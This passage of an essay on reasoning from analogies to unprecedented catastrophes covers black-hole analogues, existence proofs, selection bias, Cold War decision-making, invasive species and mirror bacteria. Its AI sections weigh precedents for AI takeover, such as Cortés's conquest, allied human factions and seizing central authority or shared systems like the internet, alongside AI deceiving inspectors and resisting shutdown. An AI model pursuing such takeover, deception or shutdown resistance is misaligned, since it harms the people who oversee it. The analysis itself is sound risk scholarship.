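Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reject the whole approach as circular. In their view, a dumb hole can help to confirm that anything accurately described by Hawking's theory gives off radiation, but not that real black holes do. Nobody knows whether the theory describes real black holes, and that is what physicists had hoped to find out. They think the Bayesian version has the same fault, since it assumes from the start that X bears on black holes. If the method worked, physicists could become more and more confident about black holes without observing one.

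One example of the complaint concerns consciousness. A functionalist thinks that any system with the right organisation is conscious, and gives this view a probability of 0.75. A dualist gives it 0.01. Both observe thousands of conscious people. Each observation is supposed to raise the probability of functionalism a little, and with it the probability that some other system, such as the population of China taken as a whole, is conscious. The dualist will object that observing individual people, however many, can't tell us anything about whether such a system is conscious.

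Bayes' rule is consistent with the dualist's view, though. A dualist expects people to be conscious whether or not organisation makes them conscious, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the thousands of observations don't change the dualist's probability. The example shows that evidence from a source can be worthless, which the Bayesian model allows, but not that it always is.

In *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) answer the charge of circularity with Galileo's argument that the Moon has mountains. The wavy line between the Moon's dark and bright parts is more probable if the Moon is the same kind of body as the Earth, with a similarly uneven surface. If it is the same kind of body, it has mountains. So the wavy line raises the probability of mountains, even though Galileo had no independent proof that light behaves the same way near the Moon. Relying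 on an unproved assumption is a fallacy in a deductive argument, but they point out that inductive arguments routinely rely on such assumptions.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, apply this to dumb holes. They think that physical similarities, such as a stable boundary that waves cannot recross, let the experiments give Hawking's prediction some support, but that significant confirmation would have to come from elsewhere, for example from direct observation.

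The middle position seems right, but Galileo is a favorable example because he could observe the Moon through a telescope, so his new evidence came from the target itself. Nappo and Cangiotti acknowledge that Galileo inferred a cause from its effect, while an argument from dumb holes infers similar effects from similar causes. They compare the argument from dumb holes to testing drugs on mice. But researchers can later give the same drugs to people and see how often the results in mice and people match. Crowther and colleagues argue that such models are informative because this kind of check is possible.

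Warnings of unprecedented catastrophes are more like the dumb-hole argument than Galileo's. Both go from similar causes to similar effects, and nobody can check the result against the target. The source can still provide some support, but how much depends on how strongly the shared assumption bears on the target, and studying the source more closely will not show that. Thébault wrote in an early version of another paper that support from analogue experiments could become "conclusive". By the formula he later defended with colleagues, this could happen only if the shared assumption would by itself make the claim about black holes almost certain.

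### Existence proofs

An existence proof is an actual case showing that something of a given kind can happen. It is the strongest evidence a single case can provide. In Bayesian terms, if something cannot happen, the probability of observing it is zero, so one genuine observation reduces the probability of the claim "this cannot happen" to zero, however confident people were of it.

The asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago shows that an impact can cause a mass extinction, but it is weak evidence of how often impacts do so. One case is consistent with a rate of one every hundred million years or one every several billion. To estimate a rate, researchers need to choose a reference class, then count the events in it and the time or opportunities in which they could have occurred.

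How much an existence proof matters depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that some threat is impossible, and would give it a probability of 5% if it were possible. The sceptic's overall probability is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. An existence proof removes the doubt about possibility and raises the figure to 5%. For someone who was already 99% sure that the threat was possible, the same proof raises it only from 4.95% to 5%. This is the same ceiling as in the black-hole case, with "it is possible" as the shared assumption. An existence proof is therefore a good answer to a flat denial, but it adds almost nothing when people agree that the threat is possible and disagree about how likely it is.

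The case must also be an example of what somebody said could not happen. The 1918 pandemic proves that influenza can kill tens of millions of people, but it does not prove that a virus can kill everyone. Anyone who cites it to support a claim about extinction is arguing by analogy again, and the step from tens of millions of deaths to extinction needs its own support.

### When the advocate would have found an analogy anyway

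The number of other cases someone passed over to find an analogy matters a great deal when the analogy is used to make a claim more probable, but not when it serves as an existence proof, because then a single case is enough to refute a claim.

History contains a huge number of events, and a determined advocate can nearly always find one that resembles the threat in question. A listener who hears the analogy has learned that this advocate, having searched, found something apt. That is the evidence E, and the advocate would probably have found something apt even if the threat were not real. Some invented numbers show the effect, starting from a prior of 1% each time:

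| What the listener learns | Probability if the threat is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that nobody selected | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 2.9% |
| The advocate searched and found an apt analogy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.05% |
| The advocate searched and found none | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

If the advocate finds an analogy, the probability rises only from 1% to about 1.05%. Failing to find one would be more informative, since it would halve the probability, but advocates do not report their failed searches. The same arithmetic applies to a person who dismisses a warning by listing earlier scares that came to nothing. There have been so many scares that such a list would be easy to compile whether or not the latest one was justified.

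These numbers apply when the listener learns only that the advocate found an analogy. A listener who examines the analogy can get stronger evidence from it. Suppose the audience accepts only comparisons in which every known condition of the original disaster also holds in the new case. An advocate might meet that standard with a probability of 0.60 if the threat is real and 0.20 if it is not, which would make the likelihood ratio 3 again. Setting the standard before the search begins also helps, as does asking someone with no stake in the matter to choose the closest comparison.

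### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who discuss risks from AI should rely much less on analogies, and one of his main complaints was about how those analogies were selected. He said an analogy can explain a new concept, put a picture in someone's mind, or serve as an example in a reference class. He did not object to the first two uses as long as nobody mistook them for arguments. An example from a reference class could support a claim, but only weakly until someone had looked for all the relevant cases, including those that evoked the wrong picture.

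Barnett criticized a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is young and attack its owner when it grows up. He asked why the animal should not be a golden retriever. He granted that the chimpanzee showed it was logically possible for an AI to turn out badly despite a good upbringing, but not that this was likely. He suspected that the speaker had passed over the dog because it would not have supported the speaker's conclusion. He objected similarly to comparisons between AI training and human evolution. Instead of analogies, he wanted object-level arguments, which are about AI systems themselves and how they work.

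Barnett's critics replied that object-level arguments contain analogies too. Barnett had written that he expected AI systems to be born into human society and shaped by people to fill human roles. One critic objected that this language makes readers think of children, and that a hidden comparison is worse than an open one because readers don't notice that they could challenge it. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. That is fair, but his expectations also rested on extending current trends. Anyone who extends a trend assumes that future systems will resemble today's in the ways that matter, which is also an analogy.

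Other critics thought it was a mistake to ask whether AI is more like a chimpanzee or a dog. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings to make a point about waves, and the comparison should be judged on that point, even though a string can be cut and a field can't. Physicists likewise found that treating the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid worked well for one prediction and poorly for another. Judging an analogy by its point does not answer the complaint about selection, however, because an analogy can make its point clearly and still be one that the speaker would have found anyway.

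Barnett was right that a selected analogy is weak evidence, but arguments about the threat itself can be selected too. An advocate can search through models and mechanisms as well as animal analogies, and may be almost as likely to find a persuasive one when the threat is not real as when it is. However, a detailed argument gives critics more to check.

In the dispute over the two animals, a critic argued that the golden retriever was the more selective choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, much as breeders selected dogs, whereas nobody has bred chimpanzees to be tame. The dispute became more useful as it turned to what tameness depends on and whether training an AI provides it. Researchers can investigate that by studying AI systems, whichever animal they compare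 them to.

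## Historical analogies and how well they predict

Historians can look up what happened after governments used historical comparisons to decide on a war or a vaccination programme, whereas nobody can yet check whether an AI will turn out more like a chimpanzee or a golden retriever. Psychologists have also run experiments on how people choose historical comparisons, and forecasters have measured how often the resulting predictions come true.

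### How decision makers choose precedents

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson decided first to bomb North Vietnam and then to send large numbers of American ground troops to the South. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied these decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992), using records of private meetings and interviews with former officials. He found that officials relied on historical analogies in private as well as in public, and that the analogies helped to explain which of several military plans Johnson chose. These findings count against the suspicion of some scholars that officials decided on other grounds and added the analogies afterwards to persuade the public.

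The Korean War was the most influential analogy for Vietnam. The United States had driven back a communist attack from the north, which suggested that intervention could work in Vietnam too. But China had entered the war in 1950 as American troops advanced towards its border. Johnson escalated step by step and rejected the harshest options, as one would expect of someone who remembered both the successful defence and China's entry.

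George Ball, the undersecretary of state, thought France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was the better comparison. In a memorandum of October 1964, he also listed differences between South Vietnam and South Korea. The United States had fought in Korea with a United Nations mandate and the support of more than fifty countries. South Korea had a stable government, unlike South Vietnam. The Korean War had begun when an army invaded across a border, while the war in Vietnam had grown out of infiltration and a rebellion inside the South. This last difference was critical because the United States had succeeded in Korea by pushing an invading army back over a line. Ball's list was good, but it did not change the policy.

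Khong's explanation was psychological. He thought that policymakers pick analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities" and then discount information that doesn't fit them. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, applies this to the Obama administration's comparisons between Afghanistan and Vietnam, and adds that people favour cases that come to mind easily. He also describes two leading interpretations of the Vietnam War, each with its own prescriptions, so officials who agreed on the comparison could still disagree about what to do.

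In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether trivial similarities influence judgement. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. Some descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, and both groups rated those players higher. Gilovich then gave 42 political science students an imaginary international crisis. One version contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and another contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, although these details had no bearing on what the United States should do. The samples were small and the answers had no real consequences. Still, the coaches judged football players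 for a living, so expertise evidently gives limited protection against irrelevant comparisons.

Analogies also influence the public. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments in which a total of 4,444 Americans read about a president facing a foreign policy decision. When the president used a historical analogy, people were on average 7.4 percentage points more likely to think he had chosen the best strategy than when he gave none. Analogies persuaded people more than appeals to gut feeling did, but no more than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice.

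Persuasiveness is a poor guide to an analogy's quality. Johnson cited the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler as a reason not to compromise in Vietnam, and Vladimir Putin has cited the same agreement to justify aggression against Ukraine. Blair and colleagues also report the historian Ernest May's 1973 finding that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that occurs to them without testing its relevance.

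### Listing likenesses and differences

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing what to do, officials should separate what they know about the situation from what is unclear and what they only presume. They should then list how each analogy anyone has raised resembles the present case and how it differs. The method is meant to stop people from using history as a shortcut. The magazine The Good Men Project quotes the book's warning about the "seductive influence of an analogy".

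One of their examples is President Harry Truman's response to the invasion of South Korea in 1950. Truman thought of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931–32, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. In all three cases other countries had failed to stop an aggressor, and worse aggression followed. The analogy supported resisting the invasion but was no help in deciding whether to go on and conquer North Korea, because in the earlier cases no outside country had sent an army against the aggressor, let alone advanced to the border of another great power. Writing out the lists might have revealed this limit.

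Neustadt had also investigated a case much closer to an unprecedented catastrophe. In February 1976 American scientists identified a new influenza virus in samples from soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One of the infected soldiers, an apparently healthy nineteen-year-old, had died. The virus was a swine flu, and scientists believed that a virus of the same type had caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate everyone in the country.

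Under Neustadt and May's method, the lists might have started like this:

| | 1918 | Early 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of virus | Swine flu, scientists believed | Swine flu |
| Deaths among healthy young adults | Very many | One |
| Spread | Worldwide | One army base, as far as anyone knew |
| Vaccine | None that worked | Manufacturers could make one |

The important unknown was whether the virus would spread beyond the base, and it didn't. According to History News Network, the government stopped the vaccinations after two months, following reports that 500 vaccinated people had developed a paralysing nerve disease and more than 30 of them had died.

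The warning may still have been reasonable, since a small chance of another 1918 could have justified a large effort. But marking the spread of the virus as unknown would have drawn attention to the intermediate option of manufacturing the vaccine and giving it to people only if the virus began to spread. Federal officials planning for a later pandemic chose that policy. Stating probabilities would also have helped. Some of the scientists involved did estimate the chance of an epidemic, but they did so as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and the estimates played no part in the decision.

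There seems to be no controlled test of whether officials who use Neustadt and May's lists make better decisions, but researchers have tested a more rigid procedure.

### Tests of structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a takeover battle and a quarrel between countries over water. The researchers disguised the conflicts and gave a short list of possible outcomes for each, so they could score every forecast as right or wrong.

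The procedure that Green and Armstrong tested has four steps:

1. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible.
2. The expert rates how similar each case is to the target.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the target.
4. An administrator derives the forecast from these answers by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

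Having the administrator make the forecast is sensible, because an expert with a favourite prediction can't ignore the listed cases at the last moment.

| How the forecast was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing an outcome at random | about 28% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

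The improvement from 32% to 46% is considerable, although more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. Working together did not make the experts more accurate. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because experts were not randomly assigned to that group, and people who can recall several similar disputes, including one they took part in, may know more about such disputes in general. The results also cover only eight conflicts and could differ for another set.

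The poor performance of unaided experts may be the more important result. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 forecasts experts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for 35 forecasts made with low confidence. An expert's certainty that a new situation is just like an old one is apparently not a reason to believe that it is.

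There is good reason to doubt that this success would carry over to events without precedent. Pay disputes and takeover battles are common, so an expert can recall several and may have taken part in one, whereas nobody has direct experience of anything close to human extinction. The participants in these disputes also tend to want the same kinds of things each time.

A more basic problem is that the procedure forecasts by copying an outcome from a past case. If no past case ended in human extinction, the procedure can never predict it, however high the risk. If a researcher relaxes the matching so that the collapse of one society counts as a precedent for the end of all societies, the forecast depends on that decision.

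Green and Armstrong later applied the method to global warming. They searched the literature and asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest past alarms that resembled the alarm over climate change, then screened the suggestions against a set of criteria. They judged all 26 of the resulting cases to have been false alarms. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". A list of only false alarms should make a reader suspicious, since people have also raised alarms about real dangers, such as smoking and lead in petrol. In the study of eight conflicts, the researchers could check whether the analogies had led to the right answer. They could not do this for climate change, so the forecast could be no more reliable than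 their choice of cases.

### Thirteen risks and their precedents

The economist James D. Miller has made one of the most extensive attempts to support a warning with precedents. His essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Miller writes that warnings about it are easy to dismiss as fearmongering because superintelligence has never existed. He names thirteen ways it could go wrong and pairs each with cases in which he thinks a similar pattern has already done serious harm.

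Miller's precedents for the risk that a more capable agent takes power include the Spanish conquests in the Americas and the spread of rabbits in Australia. He compares the risk that people become unable to switch a system off to banks that governments could not risk letting fail, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks of the internet. Engineers designed the protocol in 1989 without built-in security, and nobody can turn it off to replace it without halting the internet. He illustrates the risk that an AI learns to deceive its inspectors with Greyball, a software tool that Uber used between 2014 and 2017 to identify likely regulators and show them cars that did not exist.

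The banks and the internet protocol are good evidence that a society can come to depend on a system it knows to be unsafe. They did so because of the cost of a shutdown, and the same reason could apply to AI. Greyball is weaker evidence that an AI system will learn to deceive without being asked, because people at Uber decided to deceive regulators and wrote software to do it. The case shows that software can treat inspectors differently from everyone else, but few people would deny that it can.

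The number of precedents also adds little. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from AI systems, which can suggest an apt precedent for almost any claim in seconds. The many precedents he found are therefore weak evidence, by the earlier calculation about selective searches. The essay has to rely on how well individual cases fit. Other people have examined one of them, the conquest of the Aztecs, in detail.

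### Cortés and the Aztecs

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discussed this conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts. He argued against the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He concluded only that takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think.

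According to Kokotajlo, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He fought some of the local peoples and made allies of others who resented Aztec rule. The Aztec emperor received him in the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people, and Cortés took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Smallpox then swept through the region. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and captured the city.

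The four-step check begins with the mechanism. Cortés did not defeat an empire with 500 men. He used better weapons and skilful diplomacy to put himself at the head of a large revolt, at a time when an epidemic was killing the people he was fighting. Suppose the conclusion to be tested is that a superintelligent AI with few resources of its own could take control of the world. The rest of the check might look like this:

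| What the conquest depended on | A superintelligent AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés set out to conquer | Depends on the goals it acquires | Unknown |
| He had better weapons and more experience of conquest | More capable than people, by definition | Likeness |
| Local peoples supplied nearly all his troops | Would need people or machines to act for it | Unknown |
| Smallpox killed many defenders and few Spaniards | Could not fall ill, but would need an epidemic to occur | Unknown |
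| The Aztecs had no control over him before he arrived | Its developers build it, test it and can restrict it | Critical difference if the restrictions work |

The first row limits the analogy considerably. Cortés came to Mexico looking for wealth and power, so his success is no evidence about whether an AI would want either. At most, it is evidence about what an AI could do if it tried. People who work on AI safety disagree most about the last row. The conquest of Mexico provides no evidence on that question, because the Aztecs had no chance to inspect Cortés or lock him up before he landed.

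Someone who doubts the warning about AI takeover can point out that Cortés would have lost without his local allies. Kokotajlo draws a different lesson from them, that a takeover need not be a fight between people and machines. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up in charge, much as the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled over their former allies. This is a useful scenario to add, though we don't know how many people would side with an AI.

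### How much depended on disease?

Matthew Barnett, who later criticized AI risk analogies in general, objected in 2020 that Kokotajlo had greatly understated the role of disease. Barnett cited estimates that European diseases killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas. He also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or the Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that Europeans carried. If disease was the main cause, he argued, the conquests are a warning about pandemics and provide little evidence about strategy or technology.

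Kokotajlo replied that the conquest is nearly as surprising even after accounting for disease. If the conquerors took over a region with 10,000 times their own strength, and disease had already reduced that strength by 90%, they still defeated an opponent 1,000 times stronger than themselves. Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people does not keep 10% of its power, because its rulers and commanders are dead or dying and it may stop functioning as a society.

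Barnett and Kokotajlo both used a figure that does not fit the case well. The 90–95% estimate covers the whole period after contact, and in Mexico most of the deaths came in later epidemics, after Tenochtitlan had fallen. The 1520 epidemic was terrible but smaller, and it also struck Cortés's allies, as Kokotajlo noted. Disease therefore probably contributed less to the fall of the city than Barnett supposed, and more to Spain's ability to hold Mexico afterwards.

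Kokotajlo's other reply was the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and his enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. Keynes recommended this kind of variation among source cases.

The results also varied. Afonso captured ports, while Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, overthrew empires that were suffering from an epidemic or had recently had one. So none of the three cases shows a small force overthrowing an empire without the help of disease. After the criticism, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the limit and restated his original claims.

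### The conquests that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient examples. Three conquerors from the same small region in the same few decades seemed to him too many for coincidence. He had also known only about Cortés and Pizarro when he started. He predicted a similar story elsewhere at around that time, looked for one, and found Afonso. The prediction deserves some credit, but he was searching for a success, and history contains so many conquests that he was quite likely to find one.

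At Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a listener asked about would-be conquerors who had failed. Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He thought they were not a fair test because the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas.

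Some of the failures are still informative. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. He had the same kind of weapons as Cortés, but he found no rich empire and no large body of allies. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and kept most of their territory for about three centuries. They had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, whereas in Mexico and Peru the conquerors could take over a government that already collected tribute and gave orders.

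These cases suggest that the conquest also depended on a central authority that the invader could seize. This would be hard to discover from the successes alone, because the Aztecs and the Incas both had one. Humanity today has no single ruler, which may be in its favour, but an AI might instead use shared systems such as the internet.

The same omission affects Miller's essay as a whole. All his precedents are cases of harm, so readers can't tell how often people faced a similar threat and dealt with it, or what they did right. When a reader raised this, Miller agreed that the article "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Anyone who takes the warning seriously needs such cases, because a successful defence against a stronger opponent can show which part of the pattern people are able to interrupt.

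The conquest analogy still provides an existence proof. Cortés's conquest shows that a small force can overcome a much larger society without overwhelming technology, if it finds allies. This counters the claim Kokotajlo was disputing, that an attacker must begin with more power than everyone else combined. It does not make an AI takeover probable, and Kokotajlo wrote that the case studies prove nothing about AI.

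### Uses other than prediction

People also use history for purposes other than forecasting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the history of nuclear technology. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different. For example, a nuclear weapon is a specific military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and is largely controlled by private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of the literature does not depend on close similarity.

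One group of researchers that Hatz discusses built a model of competition in AI using a concept from the nuclear arms race, the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure. The model also uses ideas from the study of patent races, where being first brings a large reward. In the model, investing in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The analogy with the nuclear arms race helped the researchers build the model, but whether the conclusion is true of AI depends on the model's assumptions about AI.

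Other researchers look to history for warnings about policies. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is among the 43, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals will reject any agreement on AI that locks in one country's lead. Soviet spies also obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its security, so Toby Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak as well, leaving the leading developer little time to work on safety before its rivals catch up.

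Hatz counts cautionary lessons among the uses that do not require close similarity, but these two do require some. The Baruch Plan's failure is a reason to expect a similar AI treaty to fail only if the same suspicion would arise again, and Ord's argument assumes that AI secrets are about as hard to keep as nuclear ones. Both are predictions by analogy, so they need the same scrutiny as the argument from Cortés. By contrast, when researchers conclude that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, the difference between the cases supports their conclusion. For instance, inspectors can look for uranium, but software is much easier to hide.

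History can also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Between about 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered giving an international organization control of nuclear technology, a proposal that would have seemed naive a few years earlier. Hatz describes how researchers have revived the idea for AI. The precedent shows that great powers can consider such a proposal, but it gives less reason to expect them to agree to it, since they did not agree in the nuclear case.

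## Biological analogies: introduced species, mirror bacteria and evolution

Only a handful of historical conquests can be compared with an AI takeover, and whoever makes the comparison chooses which to mention. Biologists have a much larger record because people have carried thousands of species to new places, by accident or on purpose. For some biological warnings, researchers can therefore count how often similar events ended badly.

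### Introduced species and engineered organisms

In the 1980s, American scientists and companies wanted to release genetically engineered organisms outdoors, including a bacterium altered so it no longer helped frost form on crops. Nobody had experience with such releases. The ecologist Philip Regal and others argued that introduced species were the closest precedent. Like the first rabbits in Australia, an engineered organism would be new to its surroundings, could multiply and spread, and might be impossible to recall.

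The microbiologist Winston Brill objected in 1985 that an introduced species arrives with thousands of genes that are new to the place, whereas an engineered organism is a familiar one with a few genes changed. He thought plant breeding was the better comparison, and breeders had long mixed genes without creating many serious weeds. Ecologists replied that a small genetic change can have a large effect. For example, a single mutation can make an insect resistant to a pesticide.

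In 1989 James Tiedje, Regal and five other scientists wrote a report on the problem for the Ecological Society of America. They recommended that regulators judge an organism by its traits and the place where it would live, rather than by the technique used to make it. This made the choice of analogy less important, because a regulator could ask directly whether the organism would survive outdoors, displace others or pass on its new genes.

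Later experience supports this approach. The ecologist Michael Crawley and colleagues grew engineered rape, maize, sugar beet and potatoes in twelve habitats in Britain and monitored them for ten years. The engineered plants were no more invasive than ordinary varieties, as one would expect from Brill's comparison. But a grass engineered for golf courses escaped from trial fields in Oregon in 2003 and established itself in the wild. Unlike most crops, which do badly without a farmer, this grass is a hardy perennial with tiny seeds that the wind carries.

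### Five muskrats and the tens rule

In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants overran Europe in less than three decades. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025) mentions this case alongside a global data set of 1,466 attempts to introduce birds, of which 744, or 51%, failed to produce a lasting population. A person could accurately cite the muskrats to alarm an audience or the failed bird introductions to reassure it.

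The muskrats are an existence proof that a very small release can be enough. To say how likely that is, one needs a rate. The best-known estimate is the "tens rule" of the British ecologist Mark Williamson, who also applied it to engineered organisms. It holds that about 10% of the species introduced to a region establish themselves there, and that about 10% of those become pests:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one introduced species in a hundred

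Williamson used "10%" to mean anything from 5% to 20%, so the combined probability of passing both steps ranges from one in 400 (5% at each) to one in 25 (20% at each).

Observed rates vary more than that:

| What people introduced | Share that established |
|---|---|
| Insect species in general | about 10% |
| Insect species chosen to control pests | about 33% |
| Birds, counted by attempt | 49% |
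| Vertebrate species moved between Europe and North America | about 50% |

The two figures for insects come from a report by the US National Academies. The difference between them matters for engineered organisms. People who introduce an insect to control a pest choose one that suits the climate and has something to eat. An organism engineered to live outdoors is more like these insects than like a beetle that arrives by accident in a crate. Among the vertebrates in the last row, about half of the established species also spread, so roughly a quarter of all introduced species became invasive, compared with 1% under the tens rule.

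Another problem with the tens rule has the opposite effect. True success rates may be lower than recorded ones, because somebody usually notices a species that spreads, but hardly anyone records a few seeds that failed to grow. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* (2014) points out that in most cases we know nothing of the unsuccessful introductions. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for six leading ideas about invasions in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, and found that the tens rule was among the less well supported.

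Some researchers have used the tens rule to play down the danger of introduced species, and others consider that reckless. Even if the rule were exact, a low rate per introduction would not mean a low total risk. Suppose each release has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of producing a serious pest. After 1,000 releases, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This is why a low rate is compatible with what Simberloff (2024) calls a formidable scientific consensus that non-native species in general pose serious threats. The evidence for it includes an international assessment, approved by 143 governments, that counted more than 37,000 established alien species and found more than 3,500 of them harmful.

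The severity of past invasions also limits the analogy. Introduced species have helped drive many others extinct, especially on islands, but none has come close to destroying most of the life on a continent. The record can therefore support a warning that an engineered organism might become a costly pest, but anyone warning of something much worse has to explain how the new organism would differ from every past invader.

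### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently proposed such a difference. Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. None exists, and none could evolve from ordinary life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once.

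*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned that mirror bacteria could evade both immune systems and predators. The 38 signatories included researchers who had once hoped to create such organisms, as well as Tiedje and Richard Lenski, two of the seven who wrote the 1989 report on engineered organisms. They could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Two of them later wrote for Think Global Health that creating one could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

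Earlier enthusiasts had regarded mirror life as unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a kind of sandbox for experiments, because it would not interact with the rest of life. Church later signed the warning, although the biochemical premise had hardly changed. The sandbox analogy left out the fact that other organisms kill bacteria in huge numbers, so a bacterium they cannot affect loses one of the main checks on its growth.

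### Which parts of the warning depend on analogy?

Much of the argument about mirror bacteria does not need an analogy at all. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, note that chemists have made and studied mirror molecules for decades, so researchers can test how ordinary organisms respond to them. They distinguish this evidence from what they call natural analogues. The main steps of the warning divide roughly as follows:

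| Step in the argument | Main support |
|---|---|
| Viruses that kill bacteria could not multiply in a mirror bacterium | Biochemistry: the cell could not read the virus's genes |
| Immune systems would respond poorly to mirror proteins | Experiments with mirror proteins |
| Mirror bacteria could find enough food | Ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness |
| Infections would be severe | Likeness to inherited immune deficiencies |
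| The bacteria would spread through many ecosystems | Likeness to invasive species with few enemies |

The second row is strong but incomplete. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. But Zhu (2025), a biochemist who works on mirror molecules, points out that the complex sugars in bacteria are less uniform in their handedness, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, add that an experimental vaccine led mice to make antibodies against the outer coat of the anthrax bacterium, which contains a mirror-form amino acid. They conclude that the immune system would not be completely defenceless, but they would not want to rely on the part that still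 worked.

Cooper and Sweere use children born with certain immune deficiencies to judge how severe an infection with mirror bacteria might be. One deficiency disables many of the receptors that detect microbes, and another prevents immune cells from displaying fragments of them. Both cause severe infections from early life, and at least 40% of patients die despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more defences than either deficiency removes. However, the four-step check leaves an important unknown, because these children die both from lacking a defence and because the bacteria that infect them grow well in the human body. A mirror bacterium would probably grow more slowly, and the specialised tools that ordinary pathogens use to attach to tissue and damage it would probably not work.

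Cooper and Sweere call the deficiencies "not perfect analogies" and argue that even slow growth could be dangerous if almost nothing removed the bacteria. The danger depends partly on how the remaining defences are connected to the impaired ones. They could partly compensate if they work in parallel, but if they work in series, the failure of one defence could disable the rest. Patients with a single deficiency provide some evidence about this, but nobody has observed a person with all the deficiencies at once.

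James Smith, one of the signatories, made a more vivid comparison when he told 80,000 Hours that a world with mirror bacteria could be like one where you could catch Ebola from trees, a pet cat or a carrot, though he said this skipped a lot of nuance. The comparison conveys how many sources of infection there might be, but it also suggests that the infections would be as deadly as Ebola, and there is not yet enough evidence to show that.

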